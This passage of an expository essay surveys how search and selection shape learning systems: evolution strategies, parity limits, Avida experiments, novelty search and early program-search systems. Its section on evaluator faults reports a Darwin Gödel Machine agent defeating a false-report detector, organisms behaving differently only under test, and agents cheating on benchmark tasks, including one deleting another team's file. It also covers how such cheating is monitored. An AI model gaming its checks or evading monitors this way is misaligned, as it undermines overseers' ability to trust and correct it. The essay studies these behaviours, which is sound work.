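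*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as Qiu, examines how this works in practice. When the search averages N variants, the uphill parts of their noise reinforce each other, while the sideways parts point in different directions and partly cancel. The uphill movement stays the same, but the sideways movement shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With 7 billion weights and 30 variants, each step still moves the network about 15,000 times as far sideways as uphill. Further averaging helps only while the sideways movement harms performance, and on a Sudoku task the gain per step levelled off at about 30 variants.

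They also found that partway through training, all 30 variants often scored worse than the original network, yet the network kept improving. A search that kept only improvements would have stopped there. All the variants are almost the same distance from the original, so curvature lowers their scores by about the same amount, and the differences between their scores still show which directions are better. Using less noise produced more variants that beat the original but slowed overall progress, because random irregularities in the score obscured the real differences.

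Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the network a small distance towards the best of the 30 variants and ignoring the others. The network improved, but less than with the weighted average. Knowing which variant is best gives at most 4.9 bits of information, whereas 30 scores on a test of 800 problems can give up to 290, since each score has 801 possible values.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) argue instead that variants better at particular tasks are rare around small models but common around large pretrained ones. They sampled random variants, kept the best few, and had these vote on each answer. This method was competitive with standard fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, but matched or exceeded them on most reasoning tasks without changing any weights, by adding a random bias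 to the model's output scores. Much of the benefit may therefore come from voting among varied answers. Voting can't explain the results of Qiu and colleagues, because they ended up with a single improved model. An abundance of better variants can't fully explain those results either, if training continues when no variant in the population is better.

Fine-tuning also needs little information. Malladi and colleagues point out that a computer can regenerate all of their random noise from one starting number. They can therefore store the changes to a 66-billion-weight model as that number plus two bytes for each of the 20,000 steps, or about 40 kilobytes. The same is true of reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt yields one bit, the run supplies 320,000 bits. Consistent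 with this estimate, training a small add-on of about 3 million weights worked as well as training the entire 8-billion-weight model.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, suggests why so few bits are enough. Pretraining supplies far more information, but most of it is about the exact wording of text, while every bit of reward is about success at the task. After pretraining, a model may need only a small change to succeed. So few bits could not teach it language from scratch, which is consistent with Sarkar and colleagues needing large populations for pretraining.

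### Parity and the limits of averages

A score is usually an average over many examples, as is a gradient from a large batch. Michael Kearns's statistical query model describes what a learner can discover from such averages. *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) gives a precise definition. A target function f assigns +1 or −1 to every input x. For each query, the learner chooses a function F(x, f(x)) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of F over the inputs, to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. An efficient learner may make only a polynomial number of queries, and the tolerance may shrink only polynomially.

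In a correlational query, F has the form G(x) × f(x), so the answer measures only how well G agrees with the target f. Asking for a program's accuracy is a query of this kind, because a program that is right on 75% of inputs has a correlation of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 with the target. The tolerance allows for sampling error. An average over m examples is typically off by about 1/√m, so it takes around a million examples to detect a correlation of 0.001.

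Parity functions, the rules that defeat selection in Valiant's model, show how little such averages can reveal. Suppose each input has 50 bits and some of the positions are secretly chosen. The label is +1 if the chosen positions contain an even number of ones, and −1 otherwise. There are 2^50 possible targets, or about 10^15, and any two different targets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. This limits what a single query can reveal, because for any G with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2^50 parity functions add up to at most 1. The average square is therefore at most 2^-50, and a typical correlation is at most about 2^-25, or 3 in 100 million.

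The same limit applies to the gradient. If p is the network's output, f is the target and the loss is half the squared error, the slope for a weight w is the average of (p − f) × ∂p/∂w, where ∂p/∂w is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Only the part with f depends on the secret positions, and it is a correlation with a parity function. It is usually no more than about 3 in 100 million of the typical size of ∂p/∂w, which is smaller than the rounding error in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Distinguishing it from sampling error would take around 10^15 examples for a single step, or 13 days at a billion examples per second.

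*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves that the gradient is nearly the same for all such targets whatever the network's design, so adding layers or widening them does not help. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which a network did no better than guessing once the inputs reached 30 bits.

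Yet a little over 50 random examples usually contain all the information needed to find the secret set. Each example gives an equation with 50 yes-or-no unknowns, one for each position that might be in the set. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, then finds the answer in roughly 50^3 = 125,000 steps. Nearly every example supplies a full bit of information, but averaging the results into a score loses it.

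The difficulty depends on how many positions matter. If the secret set has only three of the 50, there are 19,600 possible targets. A typical correlation can then be as large as 0.7%, which would be detectable with tens of thousands of examples. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that ordinary network training learns parities at close to the best speed that theory allows. Larger parities also become learnable if the training data include the intermediate steps.

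### What selection can learn

Valiant's theory of evolvability, which supplied the conditions on a stepwise search, defines precisely what can be learned through selection. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) describes a set of possible programs, each giving +1 or −1 for every input, and a randomized mutation procedure that turns one program into another from its neighbourhood. A program's performance is its correlation with an ideal function f. In each generation, the selection procedure estimates the performance of the variants. If some are better than the current program by more than a set tolerance, it picks one of them. Otherwise it picks one that is about as good as the current program.

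A class of functions is evolvable if a single mutation procedure works for every ideal function in the class. From any starting program, the procedure must reach a performance of at least 1 − ε with high probability, for any ε > 0. Valiant's limits on generations, variants and trials may grow polynomially with the input size n and 1/ε.

In 2008, Vitaly Feldman proved that the evolvable classes are exactly those that can be learned efficiently from correlational queries. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states the theorem in both directions. One direction is easy, because measuring a variant's performance is itself a correlational query, so a learner that can make such queries can imitate selection.

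For the other direction, selection has to simulate the learner. The first step is to replace each query with questions of the form "is this correlation above a given threshold?", which can be answered by comparing variants. If each question halves the range, about ten are enough to determine a correlation to within 0.001. In general, the number of questions needed for precision τ grows only with the logarithm of 1/τ (*Evolution with Drifting Targets*, 2010). Mutation then produces variants whose performance depends on the answer, so the program that survives records the answer in its code. Later mutations use this record to make the learner's next query.

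The theorem implies that evolution with a suitable mutation procedure can learn the many useful classes of function that correlational queries can learn. This makes it look stronger than blind trial and error. The mutation procedure in the proof has the learning algorithm built into it, so the theorem gives no reason to think that simple random mutations would learn the same classes. The equivalence between evolution and correlational queries also explains why selection fails on parity.

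### What gradient descent can learn in principle

Engineers normally use stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small batch of examples. With a batch of one, there is no averaging. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, pointed out that nearly identical average gradients therefore don't prove that this method must fail on parity. The right algorithm could reconstruct the secret positions from the gradients on individual inputs.

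Abbe and Sandon (2020) went on to prove a much more general result in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. If some algorithm can learn a class of functions in polynomial time from a polynomial number of examples, then stochastic gradient descent can learn it too, on a network of polynomial size in a polynomial number of steps. The result covers parity functions, even when some of the labels are wrong. It does not hold when gradients are averaged over all the data or over large enough batches.

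The proof depends on a very unusual starting network. Networks normally start with random weights, but Abbe and Sandon choose theirs so that training makes the network carry out a general learning algorithm. Changes to some of the weights serve as memory for the examples, and other parts of the network process the stored examples. The starting network contains a method for finding the function to be learned, which for parity could be Gaussian elimination. Its weights do not depend on that function, so it does not contain the answer in advance.

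This limits what the theorem implies about advanced cognition. The theorem guarantees that gradient descent can run a good learner already built into the starting network, but a good general learner is much of what a search for advanced cognition is meant to find. The theorem is also about learning to label inputs from a fixed source, whereas advanced cognition includes solving new kinds of problems.

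The parity result does not rule out reaching advanced cognition through a search guided by scores. People can't spot a hidden 50-bit parity by looking through examples, but they can find it by writing down the equations and eliminating unknowns one at a time. A program that does this is not a parity function, so the theorem does not show that the program is hard to find. A stepwise search could fail if advanced cognition requires an ability that doesn't improve the score until dozens of parts are all correct. Nobody has shown whether it requires such an ability.

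Abbe and Sandon conclude more narrowly from their theorem that nobody can prove deep learning incapable of an efficiently learnable task without adding further constraints. Anyone arguing that gradient descent will fail to produce advanced cognition therefore has to address the networks, starting weights and data that people actually use.

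## Rewarding intermediate steps, and scores that mislead

Selection fails to find a parity rule because the score stays the same until every part of the rule is right. One remedy is to reward some of the parts. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested how much difference this makes, using Avida, a software world in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time.

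### Evolving a hard function from easier ones

Each program in Avida, called a digital organism, is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. A run started with 3,600 copies of an ancestor 50 instructions long. The ancestor used 15 instructions to copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors replaced, inserted or deleted an instruction about once every four or five times a program copied itself. Each new organism took the place of a neighbour, so programs that copied themselves faster became more common.

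An organism could earn extra computing time by reading 32-bit strings and outputting the result of a logic function. The only logic instruction among the 26 available was NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. Organisms had to build every other function from NAND, and the reward doubled with each additional NAND a function needed.

| Function | An output bit is 1 when | Computing time multiplied by |
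|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 4 |
| OR_N | the first is 1 or the second is 0 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 8 |
| AND_N | the first is 1 and the second is 0 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 16 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs are equal | 32 |

The experiment focused on EQU, the hardest of the nine functions. An organism received no reward for EQU unless all 32 output bits were correct. The shortest EQU program that Lenski and colleagues could write had 19 instructions. No single mutation of the ancestor could produce even the easiest function in the table.

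EQU evolved within about 16,000 generations in 23 of the 50 populations that had all nine rewards. It never evolved in another 50 populations that were rewarded only for EQU, although these tried more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones against 12.2 million. With only 50 populations, the true success rate in the second group could still be a few per cent, but that would be far below the first group's 46%.

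Lenski and colleagues then removed the reward for one or two of the simpler functions at a time, running ten populations for each of the 36 possible choices. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations (34%), including at least one under each condition. Evolving EQU therefore depended on rewarding some simpler functions, but not on rewarding any particular one or two of them.

Avida records every ancestor, so researchers could trace one successful lineage back to the start. EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting only births in which the offspring differed from its parent. The first program to perform it had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for EQU. All but one of the 35 were in place before the final mutation, and 22 also served simpler functions. Selection had assembled most of EQU's parts because they were useful for something else.

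Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they stacked the deck, since the goal could be built out of functions that were also rewarded. They reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly that. The reply is fair for biology, but anyone designing a search has to choose rewarded steps that lead to the goal. This was easy for Lenski and colleagues because all nine functions use the same instruction and they could list every one. Encouragingly, their choice of rewards did not have to be precise.

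### Parity with the steps filled in

EQU is two-bit parity with the answer reversed, and larger parities can be built from two-bit ones. Suppose a secret rule is the parity of 16 out of 50 input bits. There are about 5 trillion ways to choose the 16. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes how to break such a problem into smaller steps. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the parity of several bits is their product. Multiplying the 16 secret bits in pairs gives eight numbers, and repeating this gives four, then two, then the answer. The parity of k bits takes k − 1 multiplications.

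Now suppose that the training examples include the result of each of the 15 multiplications, and that the loss counts an error in any of them. For each result, the learner has to find the two earlier numbers that produced it. There are at most 64 earlier numbers, and so at most 2,016 pairs. Across all 15 results, that makes at most about 30,000 candidates. Finding each pair is still all-or-nothing, but 2,016 candidates are few enough to search.

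*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves the corresponding result for neural networks and parities over half of the input bits. The number of gradient updates grows only polynomially with input length when the network is given the intermediate results, but without them it stays close to guessing unless the number of updates is exponential. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that one update is enough for a simple transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, if training supplies the correct earlier results at every step. In the accompanying experiments, networks with intermediate results learned parities on which ordinary training made no progress.

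Somebody must already know the 16 positions to write the intermediate labels. Avida's rewards revealed much less of the solution, because they did not specify how to build EQU. People have written down the steps of long multiplication and school algebra many times, but a search on a problem that nobody has solved has to rely on looser rewards like Avida's, such as the graded sequences of training problems that Minsky called for in 1961.

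### When the score points the wrong way

In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU was harmful. It destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that exact program. Yet when the researchers undid the mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program could no longer perform it. Three of the 23 successful lineages depended on a harmful mutation immediately before the last step. A search that discarded every worse program would have missed those three routes.

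A search can easily get past one step that lowers the score if the next step raises it. A score is deceptive when reaching the goal takes a long series of steps that lower the score, while steps that raise it lead elsewhere. For example, robots in a maze might be scored by how close they end up to the exit. If a dead end lies just behind the exit wall, robots that drive into it score well. The real route starts by leading away from the exit, so a robot that follows only the first third of it scores badly, and the search discards it.

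Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed a solution called novelty search, which ignores the goal. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they used it to evolve small neural networks that steered a simulated robot. They described each robot's behaviour by the point where it stopped. A robot's novelty was the average distance from that point to the 15 nearest stopping points of other robots in the current population and an archive of earlier ones. The most novel robots became the parents of the next generation. Any robot whose novelty exceeded a threshold also entered the archive, which made later robots that stopped near the same place less novel. The search repeated these steps until a robot happened to reach the exit.

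On a maze with misleading dead ends, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting for closeness to the exit succeeded in three, no better than choosing parents at random, which succeeded in four.

Novelty search works here because there are few places for a robot to stop. If a maze is divided into a grid of 20 by 20 squares, there are only 400 distinguishable endpoints. Once robots have crashed into all the nearby walls, only a robot that steers better can end up somewhere new. Lehman and Stanley also tried a maze with part of the outer wall missing, where robots could be novel by wandering off across the empty plain. Novelty search solved that maze in only five of 100 runs, and search guided by the ordinary score solved it in two.

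Programs are much more like the open plain than the closed maze. If behaviour is described by 20 features, each with ten possible values, there are 10^20 different behaviours, nearly all of them useless. A program can print a new string of nonsense every time. Somebody therefore has to choose which differences count, and choosing well requires some idea of what the solution will look like.

Many later systems compromise by keeping an archive of varied programs while still favouring good ones. A recent example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents based on a language model rewrite their own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave every working agent in the archive some chance of becoming a parent, with a higher chance for agents that had high scores and few offspring. This version found better agents than one that always built on the latest agent.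 However, it spends computing time on descendants of mediocre agents, most of which yield no improvement.

### Scores for general cognition

Success is easy to measure for a maze robot, but a direct test of advanced cognition would be slow and would give almost every program a zero. A search therefore needs a substitute test that is quick to compute and rewards small improvements in weak programs.

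**Predicting text.** A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its loss is the average of log2(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Anything that improves prediction lowers the loss, including spelling, grammar, knowledge of chemistry and the ability to follow an argument. Like the rewards in Avida, these gains vary in size, and even a very poor program can achieve some of them, without anyone having to arrange them in order.

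The score also rewards abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the text. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a list in which each entry is the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to multiply, but a program predicting the primes has to factor. However, a reward for factoring large numbers doesn't reward the intermediate steps towards learning to do it, and for most of training such entries are just noise.

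An average over words undervalues rare skills because it weights each skill by how often it matters. An ability that doubles the probability of the right word, but affects only one word in 100,000, lowers the average loss by a hundred-thousandth of a bit, perhaps less than better comma placement would. The loss also measures agreement with what people wrote, so where most writers repeat a mistake, repeating it scores better than correcting it. And a program that only predicts fixed text gets no feedback on what would have happened if it had acted differently.

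**Checkable answers.** A search can instead reward correct solutions to mathematical problems, or code that passes its tests. The score then depends on correctness rather than wording, so a correct method that no human has thought of earns full marks. But a program has to succeed sometimes before there is anything to reward. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 32 attempts will contain no success 97% of the time. Checkable answers therefore work well alongside text prediction, which raises the success rate enough to give the search some successes to select.

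Scoring only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation. Proof-checking software fixes this for mathematics by checking every line, though it doesn't measure whether a theorem was worth proving. In much expert work, the answer arrives years later or never. No one can quickly test an economic policy or the choice of a research question.

**Competition between programs.** Opponents can supply a graded series of problems without anyone designing it, because they become harder to beat as they improve. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes an experiment in Avida in which parasites stole computing time from the organisms they infected. A parasite could infect a host only if it performed at least one of the host's logic functions. Hosts escaped by evolving harder functions, parasites then evolved those functions too, and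 the hosts ended up much more complex than hosts that had evolved without parasites. In Go and chess, programs that learned by playing themselves became far stronger than the best human players.

Winning is a relative measure, however. A program that always beats its predecessor may be cycling through strategies without improving overall, as can happen in rock, paper, scissors. It also gets no reward for handling tactics its opponents never try. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to find the weaknesses of KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned from self-play. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against it, although they played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. Millions of games of self-play had left KataGo with a large weakness, even though Go has only a few simple rules. Whether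 success at a contest carries over to other fields depends almost entirely on the contest.

A search can also generate its own problems. POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, evolved obstacle courses together with simulated walkers. It altered existing courses at random and kept a new one only if it was neither too easy nor impossible for the current walkers. It also tried walkers from each course on the others. Some of them learned to cross courses that direct training could not solve, and the course that best prepared them was sometimes one that no one would have chosen for that purpose.

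Such a search can keep producing difficult courses forever without producing anything of wider use, since gaps and stumps can always be rearranged. POET's score measures whether a course is at the right level for its walkers, not whether crossing it teaches a skill that is useful elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues describe the field's central difficulty as finding things that are interesting to humans, and note that recent systems use language models to judge this. This indirectly brings human preferences back into the score, along with the language model's errors.

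### How a search finds the faults in its evaluator

All of these scores are approximations, and selection makes their errors worse. Suppose a program's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 1,000 programs will score about 4.6 points above average, but half of that lead is error, because the search picks programs whose errors happen to be large and positive.

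Ordinary measurement noise does limited damage of this kind. A flaw that lets a bad program get a perfect score is far more serious, even if very few programs find it. If one attempt in 125 exploits the flaw, and those attempts outscore legitimate ones, the best of 30 attempts will be an exploit about a fifth of the time. With 1,000 attempts, the best will almost certainly be an exploit. An exploit found by accident then becomes the starting point for further edits.

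A search can exploit flaws in its software or scoring without any intention to cheat. Christoph Adami, who developed Avida, recalls in *Digital Evolution* that his team used to leave early versions running overnight and find strange results in the morning, because evolution had exploited a bug in the software instead of adapting to the world they had designed. In the early 1980s, a rule in the discovery program Eurisko reached the top ranking by assigning itself credit for other rules' discoveries.

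*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of such stories by Lehman, Clune and many colleagues, includes a more elaborate case. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to stop organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he had the system test every mutant separately and remove the fast ones. Copying speeds still rose, because the organisms evolved to be slow only in the tests. The repair program GenProg also produced patches that passed its tests without fixing the bugs. Zichao Qi and colleagues examined its published patches in 2015 and judged that it had correctly repaired only two of 105 bugs, far fewer than the original results had suggested.

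Zhang and colleagues state openly that the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the assumption that an agent with a higher score on coding tests is a better coder, and therefore better at improving itself. The assumption held well enough for large gains on those tests. But a higher score did not mean a better agent in a side experiment on agents that falsely reported having used a tool. They scored new versions with an automatic detector of these false reports, and one version got a perfect score by defeating the detector without fixing the problem. They noticed because the system keeps a record of every change.

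Reinforcement learning can give models the same tendency, usually called reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The older Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

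These figures cover more than fooling a scorer. Faisal mentions, for example, an agent that was supposed to free disk space and deleted a large file that another team was using. The figures also come from finished models, so they do not measure how often training rewarded an exploit. Still, they range from 0.8% to 62.8% on the same scenarios, which suggests that developers have a good deal of control over the result. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, the institute saw no connection between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and its researchers suspected the training methods.

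A low rate of exploits is less reassuring in a search than in ordinary use. At a rate of 0.8%, a user who gives an agent one task will seldom encounter an exploit, but a search that makes 1,000 attempts will produce about eight on average. Because the search keeps the attempt with the highest score, it will select an exploit if cheating scores higher than legitimate attempts.

### What the remedies cost

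The simplest remedy is to score the winners again on problems the search has never used. In the bell-curve example, a fresh test would show that the best program is about 2.3 points above average instead of 4.6. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for a related reason, to keep them out of training data. But a hidden test becomes less reliable with use, because each time a search uses it to pick the best of 1,000 programs, the choice can carry up to ten bits of information about the test. Fresh problems also don't correct for any fault they share with the original set.

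Longer tests reduce noise, but the number of tasks needed grows quickly with the precision required. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within half a percentage point takes about 10,000 tasks. With ten tasks, the typical error is 16 points. The Darwin Gödel Machine gave each new agent ten tasks and went on to more only if the agent looked promising. This saves a lot of computing but risks discarding some good agents that did badly on the first ten tasks.

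People can catch faults that no test anticipates, but they are slow. One person would need about eight working years to spend a minute on each of a million programs. Automatic monitors are faster but so far unreliable. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes 169 records of AI agents doing research, in which Meta's researchers had marked every command that involved cheating. The records average 264 commands, of which typically only one is a cheat. The best of eight models reached an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100 at finding the cheats. A monitor gets a high F1 score only if it finds most of the cheating and makes few false accusations.

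Adding a monitor's verdict to the score rewards the search for any program the monitor passes, including those that cheat in ways it misses. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detector illustrates this problem. A monitor kept out of the score stays useful as a warning for longer, but the search keeps favouring programs that cheat, and someone has to intervene whenever the monitor flags one.

Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants known loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on a monitor's judgment. This gives a dependable measure of how often agents exploit loopholes they come across. Building the loopholes into each task takes work, and a search that never uses a planted loophole may still be using one that nobody planted.

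Finally, a designer can prevent the search from changing the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues did this in part. Their agents could rewrite their own code but not the procedure that maintained the archive and chose the parents. The restriction also prevents the system from improving that procedure, even if it is poor.

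## Why stepwise program search stalled from the 1950s to the 1990s

Between the 1950s and the 1990s, researchers built several systems that searched for programs, or parts of programs, by making small changes. Each did well on some tasks and then stopped improving.

| System | What the search changed | Score | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedberg's learning machine, 1958 | Machine-code instructions | Right or wrong answer | Tasks on one or two bits |
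| Samuel's checkers player, 1959 | Weights on hand-written features | Agreement with a deeper look-ahead | Could not invent new features |
| AM, 1976 | Definitions of mathematical concepts | Built-in rules about what is interesting | Elementary number theory |
| Eurisko, early 1980s | Concepts, and the rules that guide the search | Simulated battles, or the program's own ratings | Found few powerful new rules |
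| Genetic programming, 1990s | Populations of tree-shaped programs | Total error on test cases | Short programs, mostly without loops |

### Friedberg's learning machine

As a medical student, Richard Friedberg spent a summer at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie trying to make a computer write its own programs. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he used an IBM 704 to simulate an imaginary computer, "Herman", together with a "Teacher" and a "Learner". Herman's programs were 64 instructions long. A typical task was to read two bits from memory, check whether both were 1, and put the answer in a particular place.

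Friedberg's Learner tried many programs and kept a tally for the instructions that could occupy each position. In each position, it favoured the instruction that had most often been present when the program succeeded. This method solved a few extremely simple problems, but Minsky reported that it took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would. Friedberg told the Crimson that he was not satisfied with how it had succeeded. He thought he was about as close to his goal as the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

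Tallies for single instructions can be useless. For example, if one instruction saves an intermediate result in memory cell 5 or 6, and a later instruction reads from cell 5 or 6, the program works only if both use the same cell. Each of the four possible instructions then appears in one working program and one broken one, so the tallies come out equal however long the search runs. This is a parity problem with two positions, and the right choice is clear only when the two instructions are considered together.

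Friedberg's learner did far worse than random guessing, which useless tallies alone would not explain. In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) attributed this partly to what Minsky called the mesa phenomenon, in which a failed program with one changed instruction usually fails again in the same way. Random guessing avoids this problem because it tries an unrelated program every time.

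Friedberg and colleagues then changed how the machine generated and rewarded instructions, and gave it some useful instructions to start with. The revised machine did only slightly worse than chance. Because it did better than versions without tallies, they concluded that grading single instructions could help a machine learn. Minsky disagreed. He thought every improvement had only made the search take larger and more random steps, which brought it closer to guessing. He wanted a result better than chance before accepting that the machine was learning.

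The machine did succeed, without any tallies, when Friedberg and colleagues split a problem into parts and had it solve them in order of difficulty. Splitting can greatly shorten a search. If a random program solves each half of a task once in 1,000 tries, finding both halves at once takes about a million tries, but finding one and then the other takes about 2,000. However, somebody has to know where to split the task, and the machine needs a separate test for each half.

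### Credit for groups of instructions

Minsky argued that the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines. These groups belong to larger groups, so rewarding instructions one by one can't be expected to work well.

Minsky considered this a general problem. If a game of chess involves a million internal decisions, a learner could give each one a millionth of the credit for a win. That works when the decisions contribute independently, but Minsky pointed out that machines whose decisions do so are correspondingly weak at solving problems. He quoted Allen Newell, who was designing a chess program at the time and doubted that "win, lose or draw" held enough information for a machine to learn anything in a reasonable time. Newell proposed breaking the game into goals and subgoals and rewarding the program for achieving each one.

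Minsky concluded that a learning scheme could be very general only if it reused its earlier results and was given a graded sequence of problems. The first problem has to be solvable with what the machine has at the start, the next with simple combinations of methods from the first, and so on. Otherwise, he thought, either a designer would have to supply advanced abilities from the beginning, or the machine would have to search on a scale found perhaps only in biological evolution. Even evolution, he noted, seems to have acquired special machinery early on for keeping useful groups of genes together.

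### Samuel's checkers player

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he described in 1959, ran on the same model of computer as Friedberg's and was far more successful. Samuel reported that after eight to ten hours of play, it had learned to play better than he did.

Samuel's checkers program chose its moves by looking ahead, usually at least three moves, and scoring the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre. Samuel fixed the value of pieces himself, which gave the program its goal. The stepwise search only had to find the other weights.

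Samuel's program adjusted its scoring formula by comparing two judgments of the same position. If the formula rates a position at +3, but looking several moves ahead leads to a position that it rates at +7, the first rating was probably too low. The program then gives more weight to the features that counted in the first position's favour and less to those that counted against it. The same unreliable formula produced both numbers, but Samuel argued that its quality matters less the further the program looks ahead, because by then the pieces won or lost show who is doing better.

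Samuel's program differed greatly from Friedberg's machine. It got a correction after nearly every move instead of one verdict per game, and each correction had a size as well as a direction. Credit assignment was also much easier, because the formula was a sum and the program could calculate exactly how much each feature had added to it. But the program still tended to reward the position just before a spectacular capture rather than the earlier position that had made the capture possible. Samuel found a workaround for this but no precise solution.

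The program practised by playing two versions of itself against each other. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's formula. When Alpha had lost three times, Samuel assumed that it was stuck on a minor peak and set its largest weight to zero to move it off. In the first test, Alpha won three of its first seven games and played extremely badly. By the end of 28 games, it was approaching the level of a "better-than-average player", although it had lost five of the last seven. Beta had been improving too, so those losses show little about Alpha's absolute strength. But the learning was erratic, and at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point.

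The program was limited by its list of features, which it could not extend. Samuel had supplied 38, and the program used 16 at a time, regularly swapping the least useful one for another from the list. Samuel agreed that the program ought to generate features for itself, but wrote that nobody had found a satisfactory way to do this. He couldn't even write down some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use. He had also tried scoring positions in abstract ways that ignored the usual ideas about checkers, but none of these worked.

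### AM and the rediscovery of arithmetic

In 1976, Douglas Lenat's program AM seemed to show that a machine could invent its own concepts. It began with elementary ideas about sets and lists and went on to define numbers, multiplication and primes. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes the cycle behind it. The program takes a new definition, collects examples, looks for patterns in them, and turns the patterns into testable conjectures. It then makes new definitions that let it state the best conjectures more briefly, and repeats the cycle with those definitions. AM used 243 heuristics (rules of thumb) to suggest what to try and to rate how interesting the results were, and these ratings served as its score.

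AM wrote its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language in which one program can easily take apart and rebuild another. The step that led to numbers is easy to follow in Python:

```
def same(a, b):
    if a == [] or b == []:
        return a == b
    return a[0] == b[0] and same(a[1:], b[1:])
```

This routine tests whether two lists are identical. If either list is empty, the lists match only if both are empty. Otherwise, their first items must be equal and the rest of the lists must match too. Deleting the condition `a[0] == b[0] and` stops the routine from comparing items, so it tests only whether the lists have the same length.

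AM made this generalization and then applied a heuristic called CANONIZE. According to Haase's 1987 paper on AM's successors, also titled *Discovery Systems*, CANONIZE looked for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same length would become identical. It found that replacing every item with the symbol T would do this, so all lists of three items became (T, T, T). Lenat named these lists "Numbers". Ordinary list operations then became arithmetic, since joining a list of two Ts to a list of three gives a list of five.

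AM then applied a heuristic for defining a new concept whenever some, but not most, examples of one concept were also examples of another. Some factorizations were also pairs, so AM examined the numbers they belonged to and arrived at the primes. Another heuristic restricted an operation to an interesting special case. AM applied it to addition, allowed only primes as inputs, and found that the sums covered the even numbers. It had rediscovered Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

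After this, AM made few discoveries. Lenat thought this was because its heuristics suited sets and lists, and because it had no way to find new heuristics for the fields it had reached.

### Eurisko and the fleet tournaments

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated its heuristics as concepts that it could examine and change like any others. *EURISKO* reports that Lenat expected this to be a simple extension but found it much harder. Edits that had turned one mathematical concept into another almost always made a good heuristic useless or harmful.

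He responded by designing a new language. Instead of writing each heuristic as a single block of Lisp code, he divided it into dozens of fields called slots. Separate slots held, for example, a quick check for whether the rule might apply, a slower check for whether it did, the kinds of action it could take, and its usual running time. Editing one slot was much more likely to produce another sensible heuristic than editing a block of Lisp.

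Eurisko's most famous success was in a tournament for Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Each ship had about 50 adjustable features with about ten values each, which gives roughly 10^50 possible ships, and a fleet could contain up to 100 designs. Lenat added 146 concepts about the game by hand and started Eurisko with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and tried to express the reason for the result as a rule. The changes were random at first, but the rules soon guided them.

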